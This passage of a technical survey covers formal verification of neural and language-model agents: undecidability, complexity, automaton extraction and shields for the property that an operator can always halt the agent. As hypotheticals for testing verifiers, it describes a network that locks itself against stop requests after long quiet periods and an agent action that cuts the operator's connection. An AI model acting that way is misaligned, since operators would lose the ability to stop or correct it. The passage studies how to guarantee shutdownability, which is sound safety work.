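For controllers with unbounded memory, AG EF halt is even harder to check than AG $\neg$bad. If a controller violates AG $\neg$bad, a search through its tree will eventually find the bad node, so only satisfaction may be impossible to confirm. For AG EF halt, violations can be impossible to confirm too. Given any program that reads a number, we can build a controller that counts quiet steps until the first stop request, then runs the program on this count, ignores all further inputs, and halts for good if the program stops. This controller satisfies AG EF halt exactly when the program stops on every number.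 No procedure can confirm every case in which this is true, or every case in which it is false.

### Transformers

Language models use transformers, which compute each new token of text from the earlier ones, so the earlier text can serve as memory. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) traces most proofs that transformers can simulate Turing machines to a 2021 paper by Pérez and colleagues. In their construction, each new token records one step of a Turing machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which its head moved. The text is a complete log of the computation, and the transformer can use it to look up what the machine last wrote in the current cell.

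In that proof and several later ones, the transformer needs more precise numbers or longer internal vectors as the text grows. Li and Wang (2025) removed this requirement in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*. Their transformer has a fixed number of parameters with fixed precision, and only its context window, the stretch of recent text it can read, gets longer.

The window serves as a queue, in which symbols enter at the back and leave at the front. A finite controller with an unbounded queue can simulate any Turing machine by storing the tape in a circle. To write a symbol and move right, it removes the symbol at the front and adds the new one at the back. To move left, it moves symbols from the front to the back until the required one reaches the front.

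Li and Wang's construction needs only one transformer layer with a single attention head. Each token contains a tape symbol and a machine state. Position markers have the value 2 for the oldest token in the window, 1 for the newest and 0 for the rest. The attention mechanism selects the token with the highest value, so it always reads the oldest symbol. The rest of the network combines this symbol with the state in the newest token and looks up the next token in a transition table. The new token enters the window and the oldest drops out.

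A longer window requires changing the position markers according to a simple formula, but no other parameters. Li and Wang also prove that a window of length $s$ gives a transformer of fixed size exactly as much power as a Turing machine with memory proportional to $s$. For any given window length, the agent is therefore a finite-state controller, and its properties are decidable in principle. However, it is undecidable whether a forbidden output occurs for some window length. If the simulated machine is programmed to wait forever when it runs out of space, such an output occurs for some length exactly when the original machine halts.

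Undecidability can also arise when the transformer is fixed and only the prompt varies. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) constructs a single transformer of fixed size that can compute any computable function given the right prompt. No algorithm can therefore decide for every prompt whether this transformer will ever produce a given output. The paper notes that real systems have bounded context windows, and that training would not necessarily produce such a transformer.

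In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) tested an existing model, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001. They kept the size of the context window fixed but let the window slide along a text of unlimited length. In each round, the model reads the next part of the text, its output is added to the end of the text, and the window moves forward by one symbol. The text thus acts as a queue outside the model.

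They translated a small universal Turing machine into 2,027 rules for this process, each of which replaces a short context with one or two symbols. With a single system prompt and no randomness in its output, the model applied every rule correctly. The rules that produce two symbols are essential because with only one new symbol per round, the text could never grow longer than the original input, so the memory would be bounded. In ordinary text generation, a model normally reads the most recent text instead and continues from there. The unlimited memory comes from the software that stores the text.

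### Agents that write notes or files

An agent that saves notes or files is in the same position. Even with a fixed context window, its language model can work with an unlimited amount of information if it can read part of a file, change it and move on to another part. The model then acts as the Turing machine's finite control, and the files act as the tape. Schuurmans showed in 2023 that a language model with an external memory can simulate a universal Turing machine. One objection was that the surrounding software did part of the computation when it interpreted the model's output. This makes no difference for verification, because the property concerns the whole agent, including that software.

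How an agent can use its files therefore matters more than how much it can store. Suppose a finite-state frame runs the agent and keeps its unfinished tasks on a stack of unlimited height. If the frame can read only the top task and has no other unbounded storage, every MSO property of the frame is decidable, even if the model's choices are treated as arbitrary inputs. If the agent can also search and edit the whole stack, it can use the stack as a Turing machine tape, and MSO properties are no longer decidable in general.

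### Verifying particular networks

An undecidable problem can still have easy cases, so verification programs for agents with memory can answer "yes", "no" or "unknown". Such a program is sound if every "yes" or "no" it gives is correct. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) presented the first sound algorithm for checking recurrent agents against properties that have no time limit. The 2025 paper by Hosseini and colleagues extended the approach to full LTL, and their program proved, for example, that a trained recurrent policy keeps a simulated pole balanced forever.

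They illustrate the difference between "unknown" and "yes" with a small recurrent network. Its hidden state is a number $z$ that starts at 0. At each step it receives two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad z_{new} = \mathrm{ReLU}(z + y_1 - y_2).$$

Suppose $z$ must never exceed 2. A fast method called bound propagation tracks only the range of each variable. Since $y_1$ can be as large as 1 and $y_2$ as small as 0, its upper bound on $z$ rises by 1 at each step. After three steps the bound is 3, so the method returns "unknown". But $y_1$ is never larger than $y_2$, because $x_2 - x_1$ is never larger than $x_1 + x_2$. So if $z$ is 0, it stays 0 whatever the inputs are, and the requirement always holds.

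This second argument uses an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains the start state and that no step can leave. If no state in the set is bad, the agent can never reach a bad state. Checking a proposed invariant is often much easier than finding one, so a developer who understands why an agent is safe can supply the invariant and have a program check it. For AG EF halt, the developer can instead supply a measure of progress. For K, this measure is the number of requests still needed.

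Restricting the class of networks can also make a question decidable, but the resulting algorithm may be useless in practice. Chen and colleagues give an example with networks that generate strings at random. No algorithm can decide in general whether some string has a probability above a threshold $c$. If the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1, an algorithm can decide this by going through the strings and adding up their probabilities until it finds one above the threshold or the remaining probability is less than $c$. However, no computable function of the network's size bounds the length of the most probable string, and no algorithm can decide whether a given network's finite-string probabilities add up to 1.

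Better methods can reduce the number of "unknown" answers, but no sound program can eliminate them for all controllers with unbounded memory. A developer can still require a "yes" from the program before running an agent. This rule will reject some safe agents, which the developer then has to simplify or prove safe by other means.

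## Neural policies with bounded memory

The undecidability results depend on unbounded memory, which no physical computer has. A network on real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and a language model reads at most as many tokens as fit in its context window. Every such agent is a finite-state controller with a regular behaviour tree, so Rabin's method covers neural policies too, but these controllers have far too many states for the method to be useful.

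### Counting the states

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) points out that a recurrent network with $D$ hidden units of $k$ bits each is equivalent to a finite automaton with $2^{kD}$ states. A fairly small network with 256 hidden units of 16 bits therefore has $2^{4096}$ states, or about $10^{1233}$. A context window of one million tokens, each from a vocabulary of 200,000, has $200{,}000^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible contents, or about $10^{5{,}301{,}030}$. If the agent also writes files, every bit on the disk doubles the number of states.

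No computer could store the transition table of even the recurrent network, because the observable universe contains only roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. The depth limit for AG EF halt is one less than the number of states, so it is also too large to be useful here.

Binary decision diagrams avoid listing the states, but stay small mainly when each variable depends on few others. In a recurrent network, each hidden unit usually depends on all the hidden units of the previous step. Many recurrent networks also multiply computed values together, and Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that diagrams for multiplication grow exponentially with the number of bits, whatever the order of the variables.

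These counts are only upper limits. The network may never reach most of its states, and many of those it reaches may have identical subtrees. A 256-unit network trained to imitate G could have only three kinds of behaviour. But finding out which states the network can reach is much the same problem as the check itself.

### Small networks and enormous automata

A small network can represent an enormous automaton because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of units. For example, a controller could use 100 hidden units, each 0 or 1, to count stop requests in binary. When a request arrives, a digit flips if all lower digits are 1, which a few neurons per digit can compute. The controller keeps acting until all 100 digits are 1, then halts permanently.

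A few hundred neurons can implement this controller, but its transition table has $2^{100}$ rows, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. No smaller table gives the same behaviour, because each state requires a different number of further requests before the controller halts. The controller satisfies AG EF halt, yet an operator sending a billion requests per second would need about 40 trillion years to stop it.

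Anyone who knows the design can prove the property in one line, since each request reduces the number still needed, but a general algorithm has to work without that knowledge. The table gives the worst-case complexity for three kinds of fixed-precision network, as a function of the network's size rather than its number of states.

| Network | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | Does some permitted input give a forbidden output? | NP-complete |
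| State-space model | Does some input sequence lead to a given output? | PSPACE-complete |
| Transformer | Does some text of any length lead to a given output? | EXPSPACE-complete |

The first result comes from *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026). The problem is also NP-complete for exact arithmetic, and the proof uses a structure that practical tools exploit. For any input to the network, each ReLU neuron is either active and passes its own input on, or inactive and outputs 0. Once we guess which neurons are active, the network is linear, and linear programming can quickly determine whether a suitable input exists.

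*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard for quantised networks, which round their numbers to a fixed number of bits. According to Alsmann and colleagues, many readers wrongly concluded that rounding makes verification harder. The 2020 proof relies on requirements written as formulas about individual bits, and even with these, the problem remains NP-complete if the precision is fixed.

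State-space models are recurrent networks whose memory update is linear in the previous memory, and some language models use them in place of attention. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, proved the PSPACE result for a common variant in which the current input controls how much of the memory to keep. An algorithm can guess the input sequence one symbol at a time and store only the current hidden state and a step counter. For a network with 4,096 bits of hidden state, the state and counter together take about one kilobyte, and a version without guessing needs a few megabytes. The search can still take too long, because the shortest sequence that leads to the output can be exponentially long, as it is for the 100-digit counter.

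Transformers can describe even larger automata. Bergsträßer and colleagues study a simplified kind in which each position in the text reads exactly one other position, the one with the highest attention score. They construct a small transformer that accepts only extremely long texts:

1. The text consists of blocks, each with a binary number of $n$ digits and a symbol. Each block looks back at the previous one to check that the number has risen by 1, so a complete row has $2^n$ blocks.
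2. After the last number, a new row starts at zero. Each block also looks back at the most recent block with the same number, which is the one directly above it in the previous row. The transformer can therefore check a grid with any number of rows.
3. Each row represents the tape of a Turing machine at one step, and the transformer checks that it follows from the row above. The machine counts in binary with $2^n$ digits and accepts when all of them are 1, which takes at least $2^{2^n}$ steps.

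For $n = 10$, the machine counts with 1,024 digits, and the shortest accepted text has more than $10^{308}$ rows. An automaton that accepts at least one text accepts one shorter than its number of states, so an automaton equivalent to the transformer needs more than $10^{308}$ states. For $n = 20$, it needs more than $10^{315{,}000}$ states, although the transformer grows only polynomially with $n$. An equivalent recurrent network needs at least $2^n$ bits of hidden state.

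Since the same construction works for other Turing machines, deciding whether a transformer accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. Every algorithm for it needs exponential memory in the worst case, and the proof does not depend on an unproved conjecture such as ETH.

The result depends on texts that no real context window could hold. If the text has a length limit, one can guess a text and run the transformer on it, so the problem is in NP relative to that limit. But an agent can run for far more steps than its window has tokens. Li and Wang's construction uses a window of length $s$ as the memory of a Turing machine, so deciding whether such an agent ever produces a forbidden output is PSPACE-hard.

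Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformers that cannot contain such large counters. For example, if a transformer reads only earlier positions and always chooses the first of several equally good matches, a block cannot find the row directly above it. The problem is then solvable in nondeterministic exponential time, which is probably easier. Experiments so far give mixed evidence on whether training ever produces transformers as compact as the one in the proof.

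### Encoding a fixed number of steps

Most tools for neural agents check what can happen within a fixed number of steps. The 2020 conference paper by Akintunde and colleagues encodes each ReLU neuron with four inequalities. If the neuron's input $x$ lies between $l$ and $u$, its output $y$ satisfies

$$y \geq 0, \qquad y \geq x, \qquad y \leq u\,\delta, \qquad y \leq x - l\,(1 - \delta),$$

where $\delta$ is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. For example, let $l = -3$, $u = 5$ and $x = 2$. With $\delta = 1$, the second and fourth inequalities force $y = 2$. With $\delta = 0$, the third requires $y \leq 0$ and the second requires $y \geq 2$, so there is no solution. For $x = -1$, only $\delta = 0$ works, and it gives $y = 0$.

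The tool combines the inequalities for all steps with the negation of the property. Any solution describes a violation, including the starting state and every action. If no solution exists, the property holds up to the chosen number of steps.

Each recurrent unit adds one yes/no variable per step. The 256-unit network therefore has up to $2^{256}$ patterns of active neurons after one step, far fewer than its $2^{4096}$ states. After 16 steps, there can be as many patterns as states.

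Possibility properties are harder to check than safety properties. To refute "the agent stays safe for $k$ steps on every path", the solver needs only one bad path, so a single chain of $k$ copies is enough. To refute "some path leads to a halt within $k$ steps", it must find a starting state from which no path does. With two possible inputs at each step and $k = 20$, it must encode more than a million paths. Akintunde and colleagues proved that checking safety up to a time limit is co-NP-complete, while checking all of CTL with time limits is PSPACE-hard.

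Bound propagation can remove many of the yes/no variables, and sometimes the ranges it calculates are enough to prove the property. If the range of a neuron's input contains no negative numbers, the neuron is always active, and the tool can fix $\delta = 1$. In the small recurrent network with hidden state $z$, for instance, $x_1 + x_2$ is never negative, so $y_2$ needs no yes/no variable.

These ranges usually include values that can never occur. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used tool, describes how to enclose all states that a system can reach in one step. The excess accumulates over many steps. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on automated drug delivery, cites this accumulation as the reason tools that propagate such sets cannot give guarantees without a time limit.

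The finite-computer objection also applies to the proofs. Most tools assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its numbers, so it may violate a property proved for the exact version. Alsmann and colleagues warn that ignoring this difference can have severe consequences.

### Experiments

Akintunde and colleagues tested their 2020 method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. It consists of nine feed-forward networks, one for each possible previous instruction to the pilot, and each network has five hidden layers of 20 units. Once per second, the system tells the pilot whether to climb or descend, and the pilot responds with one of three accelerations. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above another and descending towards it. The two aircraft must be more than 100 feet apart vertically after $k$ steps.

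At an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, the aircraft stayed safe for all six steps that the tool checked. Checking one step took 0.6 seconds, and checking six took 797 seconds. The tool encoded each sequence of pilot responses separately, which gave $3^6 = 729$ encodings for six steps, and solved several at once. With a single combined encoding, checks of four or more steps exceeded the two-hour limit. At 22.5 feet per second, the tool found a violation at the third step in under two seconds. The system had told the pilot to climb at every step, but the aircraft could not slow its descent in time.

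Work on recurrent agents began with Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*. They converted the recurrent network into a feed-forward network with a copy for each step, but this network quickly becomes very large as the number of steps grows. In 2023, Hosseini and Lomuscio instead described each hidden state in terms of the previous one, which takes fewer variables. To prove that a condition always holds, their method calculates every action the network could take while the condition holds, whatever the history, and checks that none of these actions can break it.

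The 2025 paper by Hosseini and colleagues adds bound propagation. Its authors compared all three methods on a simulated moon lander in unpredictable wind, controlled by a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units. The question was whether the lander's tilt stays below a given angle after exactly $t$ steps. These are the times in seconds for an angle of 6 degrees, with a limit of 10,000 seconds:

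| Method | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akintunde and colleagues (2019) | 23.1 | 413.8 | 8,648.9 | over limit |
| Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) | 5.8 | 25.6 | 77.7 | 1,392.0 |
| Hosseini and colleagues (2025) | under 0.1 | 0.2 | 50.4 | 396.2 |

Hosseini and colleagues say their method is about an order of magnitude faster than the 2023 method for longer horizons, but at ten steps the times they report differ by a factor of only 3.5 to 4, depending on the angle. In another experiment, with two or four agents that each had two recurrent layers of eight units, the running time grew almost exponentially over horizons of up to nine steps.

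Networks with the same number of units can differ in how hard they are to verify. For the pole-balancing task, which has no time limit, the tool took at most 12 seconds at each of four angle limits for a network with two layers of 16 units. For a network with one layer of 32 units, it ran out of time at two of the four. The proofs apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the simulator, not the simulator itself, whose equations contain sines and cosines.

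Research from 2026 has not removed these limits. *Closing the Loop* (2026) presents a method for verifying neural controllers and makes the time horizon part of its definition of the system. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) names recurrent policies and multi-agent systems as the two settings that most clearly expose the limits of current methods.

### Estimating violations by sampling

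In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) verify recurrent policies approximately. For a given situation, such as a robot next to an obstacle, they estimate what fraction of the hidden states that could occur there would lead to a bad action. During training, they record which hidden states occur in which situations, and train a classifier to recognise such states. They then sample random hidden states, discard those the classifier classifies as impossible, and test the policy on the rest.

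They compared this sampling method with an exact calculation on robots that navigate a grid. The exact calculation took 223 seconds for a network with four recurrent units and 1,051 seconds for one with eight, and did not finish within 45 minutes for one with twelve. Sampling took a few hundredths of a second or less in every case, not counting the time to train the classifier.

For the smallest network, the exact calculation gave a violation rate of 1.44%, and sampling with the classifier gave 1.42%. Without the classifier, the estimate was 23.87%, because most random hidden states do not correspond to any possible history. Methods that enclose the hidden states in simple ranges also include such states, so they can report violations that would never happen.

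For the twelve-unit network, the estimate was 0.79%, with an error of up to 2.61 percentage points at 99% confidence. The true rate could therefore be zero or above 3%. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many samples, so the method is poorly suited to ruling out very rare violations. Its guarantee also depends on how well the training runs covered the possible histories.

### What a bounded check leaves out for AG EF halt

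A bounded version of AG EF halt requires that every node down to depth $d$ can reach a halt node within $k$ steps. Neither passing nor failing this check determines whether the original property holds. A controller could behave like G for the first $d + k$ steps and then, if it is still acting, move to a locked state like B's. It would pass the bounded check but violate AG EF halt. The 100-digit counter satisfies AG EF halt but fails the bounded check for every $k$ that a computer could handle.

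Other finite-depth checks have the same weakness, because no finite beginning of a tree determines whether AG EF halt is true. A bounded check is enough only if something outside the agent reliably ends each run after a fixed number of steps.

The same encoding can sometimes prove the unlimited property if it starts from a larger set of hidden states. Marzari and Marchesini tested gated recurrent units, in which every hidden value stays between −1 and 1 if it starts there. An engineer can therefore let the hidden state take any values in this range, allow any other observations, and check whether $k$ stop requests in a row always halt the agent. Because the requests are fixed, the solver needs only one chain of $k$ copies of the network. The gates need approximations because they are not piecewise linear.

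If the answer is yes, AG EF halt holds without a time limit, so the operator can halt the agent from every node of the tree. If the answer is no, the violation may start from a hidden state that no history produces. The engineer then has to find a smaller set of hidden states that the network provably never leaves, and repeat the check.

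## Replacing or guarding the network with something checkable

When a direct check of a neural policy takes too long, a developer can still get a guarantee by checking something smaller. The developer can extract a finite-state controller from the network and check that instead, or keep the network and place a verified component, called a shield, between its outputs and the world. A third option is to look for a certificate, a function that proves a property holds for all time once a solver has checked how the function's value changes in a single step.

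### Learning an automaton by queries

Dana Angluin's L\* algorithm (1987) reconstructs a finite automaton from two kinds of query, without access to its internal states. A membership query returns the automaton's output after one particular history. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, returns a history on which it is wrong.

To learn controller B, L\* keeps a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation. Two histories with different rows must lead to different states.

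At first the table contains only the current outputs. B acts after the histories $\varepsilon$, 0 and 1, so L\* proposes a controller with one state that always acts. The history 01 refutes this proposal, because B halts there. L\* now adds the continuation 1 to the table, finds three different rows and proposes three states. In this second proposal, a stop request at the first step leads back to the start state, because $\varepsilon$ and 1 still have identical rows. The history 101 refutes it, since the proposed controller halts there and B keeps acting. The continuation 01 then separates the two rows:

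| History | Output now | Output after 1 | Output after 01 | State of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | act | act | halt | s |
| 0 | act | halt | halt | w |
| 01 | halt | halt | halt | h |
| 1 | act | act | act | l |

The third proposal is exactly B. The second satisfies AG EF halt, but B does not, so a wrong "yes" to the second equivalence query would have led a model checker to approve the agent.

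Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied L\* to recurrent networks that accept or reject strings. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network. Equivalence queries are probably intractable, so the method approximates them. It divides the network's hidden states into regions, starting with a single region, and treats each region as a state of a second, rough automaton. Whenever this automaton and the one L\* proposes disagree about a string, the method runs the network on that string to find out which is wrong. If the proposal is wrong, L\* receives the string as a counterexample. If the rough automaton is wrong, the method splits one of its regions in two. The method stops when the two automata agree or time runs out.

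Weiss and colleagues trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata and allowed 30 seconds to extract an automaton from each. In 36 cases, the extracted automaton exactly matched the one used for training. They compared this with an older method that divides the range of every hidden value into equal intervals. The older method had not finished after 1,000 seconds, and its automata often had more than 60,000 states.

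The search also found mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that it wrongly accepted "25.net". But extracting an automaton from this network failed. After about three minutes, L\* produced a 134-state automaton that did little better than chance on the training strings, and the next round ran out of time.

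Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the two automata does not prove that either matches the network. In one of the 54 experiments, the search accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

### Discretising the memory

A second approach makes the network's memory finite. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, trained a small extra network that compresses the hidden state into a list of values, each −1, 0 or 1, and reconstructs the hidden state from it. They inserted this network into the recurrent loop, so that everything the policy remembers must pass through the list. A similar component reduces each observation to a symbol. They then ran the policy, recorded every transition that occurred, and merged equivalent states.

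Merging reduced one controller extracted for the Atari game Pong from 373 states to three. It distinguished only ten observation symbols and still achieved the maximum score of 21. Its next state depended only on the current symbol, so playing Pong had not required the original network's memory. The controller for Bowling played a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what was on the screen.

Extraction worked less well on Breakout, where the network scored 773 but the best extracted controller scored 423. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The extracted controller never pressed it, and the game timed out. Koul and colleagues blame poor reconstruction of rare situations. This kind of error is worrying for AG EF halt because stop requests are also rare.

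Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, added model checking to this method. Their procedure is a loop:

1. Extract a controller. If the compressed list has $b$ entries, the controller has at most $3^b$ memory states.
2. Combine it with a finite model of the environment, which gives a Markov chain, and calculate the probability that the requirement holds.
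3. If the probability is too low, find the combinations of memory state and environment state that are responsible.
4. If the controller chooses almost at random there, the network has probably seen too few such situations, so generate more training data that starts from them. Otherwise, allow a longer list and extract again.

In the introductory example, the agent cannot distinguish three of the environment's states and must reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. A controller with one memory state that always moves up succeeds with probability 1/3. Its choices are not random, so the procedure adds memory. A controller with two memory states meets the requirement by alternating between up and down.

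In the largest experiment, an agent had to reach a target among moving obstacles in an environment with 160,000 states. The extracted controller, which took 8,173 seconds to compute, had nine memory states and succeeded with probability 0.98. A standard solver that works directly on the model ran out of memory on a version with only 625 states. Carr and colleagues say that their results are within 2% of the optimum, but in one maze the extracted controller's expected cost was 13.29, about 10% more than the 12.04 that another solver achieved.

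Hudák and colleagues have since extended extraction to larger environments. One of their two methods arranges recorded histories in a tree and merges nodes whose subtrees look statistically similar. This is the construction that turns a regular tree back into a controller, but with a finite sample in place of the whole tree. The other method trains a new network whose memory is a choice among a fixed number of states, so the developer can decide how large the controller will be. The table gives the probability of success for three tasks, with the second extraction method and three memory states:

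| Task | Environment states | Direct solver | Neural policy (estimated) | Extracted controller (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Training took about 23 minutes and extraction took two to eight. On a smaller task with 11,000 states, the direct solver was clearly better. Extraction also lost more performance when a single controller had to handle thousands of variants of an environment. In one such task, the gap between the network and the extracted controller widened as the network improved. The gap disappeared when Hudák and colleagues let the new network store continuous values, so the limited memory had caused it.

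### When a proof about the controller applies to the network

A proof about an extracted controller applies to the network only if both give the same output after every history. Suppose a network behaves like G but locks itself after 1,000 consecutive steps without a stop request. Random test inputs practically never contain such a stretch, so extraction would return G, which passes the check for AG EF halt. But operators seldom intervene in normal use, so the network might lock itself on the first day.

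Extraction can also produce a controller that violates a property the network satisfies. For the network that counts stop requests with 100 binary digits, extraction would return a single state that always acts. This controller violates AG EF halt, which the network satisfies.

One remedy is to prove the match. For each controller state $q$, the engineer proposes a set $R_q$ of hidden states and has a solver check three conditions:

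- the network's initial hidden state is in the set for the controller's start state;
- from every hidden state in $R_q$, the network gives the same output as the controller in state $q$;
- on input $x$, every hidden state in $R_q$ leads to one in $R_{q'}$, where $q'$ is the controller's next state.

By induction, the network and the controller then agree after every history. For G, the third condition takes six checks, one for each pair of state and input, and each check involves only one step of the network. Finding suitable sets is hard because a set that is too small will have transitions that leave it, and one that is too large will contain hidden states with the wrong output.

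The other remedy is to deploy the extracted controller and discard the network. The guarantees of Carr and colleagues and of Hudák and colleagues apply to such a controller. The developer then accepts whatever performance the extraction lost, and the calculated probabilities are only as accurate as the model of the environment.

The Atari controllers would still need a neural network in deployment to translate each screen image into a symbol. A model checker that treats the symbols as arbitrary inputs can still prove that a forbidden output never occurs. To establish AG EF halt, the engineer would also have to show that an operator can cause the network to produce the symbols that lead to a halt.

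### Church's problem

One can also construct a controller directly from the requirement, instead of extracting one from the network and then checking it. In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked for an algorithm that takes a requirement on inputs and outputs and either produces a finite-state machine that meets it on every input sequence or reports that no such machine exists.

This is difficult because the machine must choose each output before it receives later inputs. For example, a specification might require the machine to output "halt" exactly when the next input will be a stop request. Every complete input sequence has a correct output sequence, but no machine can always produce it, because it would need to know the next input in advance.

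Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved Church's problem in 1969, and Rabin gave a solution with tree automata in 1972. A behaviour tree has one label at each node, so two futures that share a history share the outputs along it. The construction first turns the requirement into a deterministic automaton on single paths, then runs this automaton on all paths of a tree at once and tests whether the resulting tree automaton accepts any tree. If it does, then by Rabin's basis theorem it accepts a regular tree, which gives the controller. For the requirement about the next input, the tree automaton accepts no tree, because every node would need the label "halt" for paths through its child on input 1 and "act" for paths through its child on input 0.

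This kind of construction is now called reactive synthesis. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case if the requirement is an LTL formula. A more practical obstacle is that nobody can write down everything a useful agent should do. It is fairly easy to state in logic that a self-driving car must never run a red light, but much harder to state how a particular passenger likes to be driven, which a network can learn from rewards.

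### Shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) therefore uses synthesis only for the requirements that must always hold, and leaves everything else to the learner. The shield is a finite-state machine that reads the same events as the learner. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions before each choice. A post-posed shield replaces the learner's chosen action only if it is unsafe.

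Consider a shield for the requirement "never act after a stop request". The first step is to write the requirement as a game. In each round, the environment picks an input and the shield then picks an output:

| State | Input | "act" leads to | "halt" leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | 0 | free | free |
| free | 1 | error | stopped |
| stopped | 0 or 1 | error | stopped |

The second step is to find the states from which the shield can avoid "error" forever. We start with the set containing "free" and "stopped" and remove any state where, for some input, every output leads outside the set. Neither state is removed, because "halt" always leads to a state in the set.

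The last step is to allow exactly the outputs that stay within the set. The resulting shield passes the network's output on unchanged until the first stop request, and from then on replaces every "act" with "halt".

Behind this shield, G and B have the same behaviour tree. Both act until the first request and then halt for good. The proof that no "act" gets through after a request also covers a recurrent network with $10^{1233}$ states or a language model with a long transcript, because the shield responds only to the inputs and the proposed output.

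The shield in this example can intervene at the last moment, but shields often have to act earlier. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to one litre flows out per second, and one to two litres per second flow in while the inlet valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening it at 94 litres breaks no rule immediately, but the level could reach 100 before the valve may close again. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. The game for this requirement has 602 states, and the program built the shield in less than a second.

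Building a shield that accounts for future steps requires a model of how the environment can react. The model may be coarse, as long as it includes everything that can really happen. For example, if water flowed into the tank at three litres per second, the guarantee would no longer hold. The construction counts any departure from the model as a win for the shield, since no shield can handle every conceivable environment.

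Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that their shields interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far, that action could lead to a violation whatever the learner did afterwards.

In their experiments, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. Without a shield, it was still crashing at the end of training, but with one, which took two seconds to compute, it never crashed and learned faster. In the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented every violation without changing the learner's score. The learner saw only the screen, but the shield read the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator, whereas a shield on a real submarine would depend on the submarine's sensors.

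The shield has to stay in place after training. If it always corrects the learner's unsafe choices, the learner may never learn to avoid them. Even if the learner is penalized for each correction, its final policy may still make some unsafe choices.

Recent work has made shields easier to build. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a single function call translates a simulated grid world into a model for the model checker PRISM, and the program computes the shield once, before training. The user does not have to write the model or even look at it, but the guarantee then depends on the translation being correct. The paper tests shields in two environments. In one, an adversary tries to catch the agent, and the shield assumes that the adversary plays as well as possible. In the other, the agent walks on slippery ground next to lava. It may be impossible to rule out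 an accident there, so the experiments compare shields with different risk thresholds.

Shields do not ensure that an agent completes its tasks. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of language-model agents in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings.

### Why AG EF halt is harder to enforce

AG EF halt is a liveness property, so no single action violates it, and a shield that judges one action at a time has nothing to block.

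In fact, no shield can guarantee AG EF halt and also leave alone every policy that already satisfies it. Suppose such a shield existed:

1. Put it in front of a policy that always acts. To guarantee the property, the shield must replace "act" with "halt" at some node $v$.
2. Now take a policy that acts at every node down to the depth of $v$ and halts at every node below. This policy satisfies AG EF halt.
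3. On the way to $v$, both policies have proposed "act" at every step. The shield cannot tell them apart and makes the same replacement, although the second policy needed no correction.

The solution is to enforce a stricter requirement, one that a single action can violate. The shield for "never act after a stop request" also guarantees AG EF halt, because a stop request halts the agent from any node. If the agent needs time to save its work, a shield could instead count the steps after the first request and force a permanent halt after ten. Either shield will sometimes overrule a policy that would have stopped on its own a little later.

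This assumes the requests still reach the shield. If one of the agent's actions could cut the connection to the operator, the environment model must include that connection so that the shield can forbid the action.

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak et al., 2025) presents shields for liveness properties of single paths, such as "visit the charging station infinitely often". No finite history can show whether such a property holds, so the shield uses local obligations computed from a parity game. For example, a robot that keeps passing a certain junction must take the turn towards the charging station from time to time.

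The shield raises the probability of actions that meet these obligations, and the user can change the parameter that controls by how much at any time. The robot mostly follows its original policy when the value is low, but heads for the station when it is high, for instance because the battery is almost empty. If the robot can get from any part of the permitted region to any other, a small enough value keeps the expected reward as close to the unshielded optimum as desired. The method requires knowing which moves are possible, but not their probabilities.

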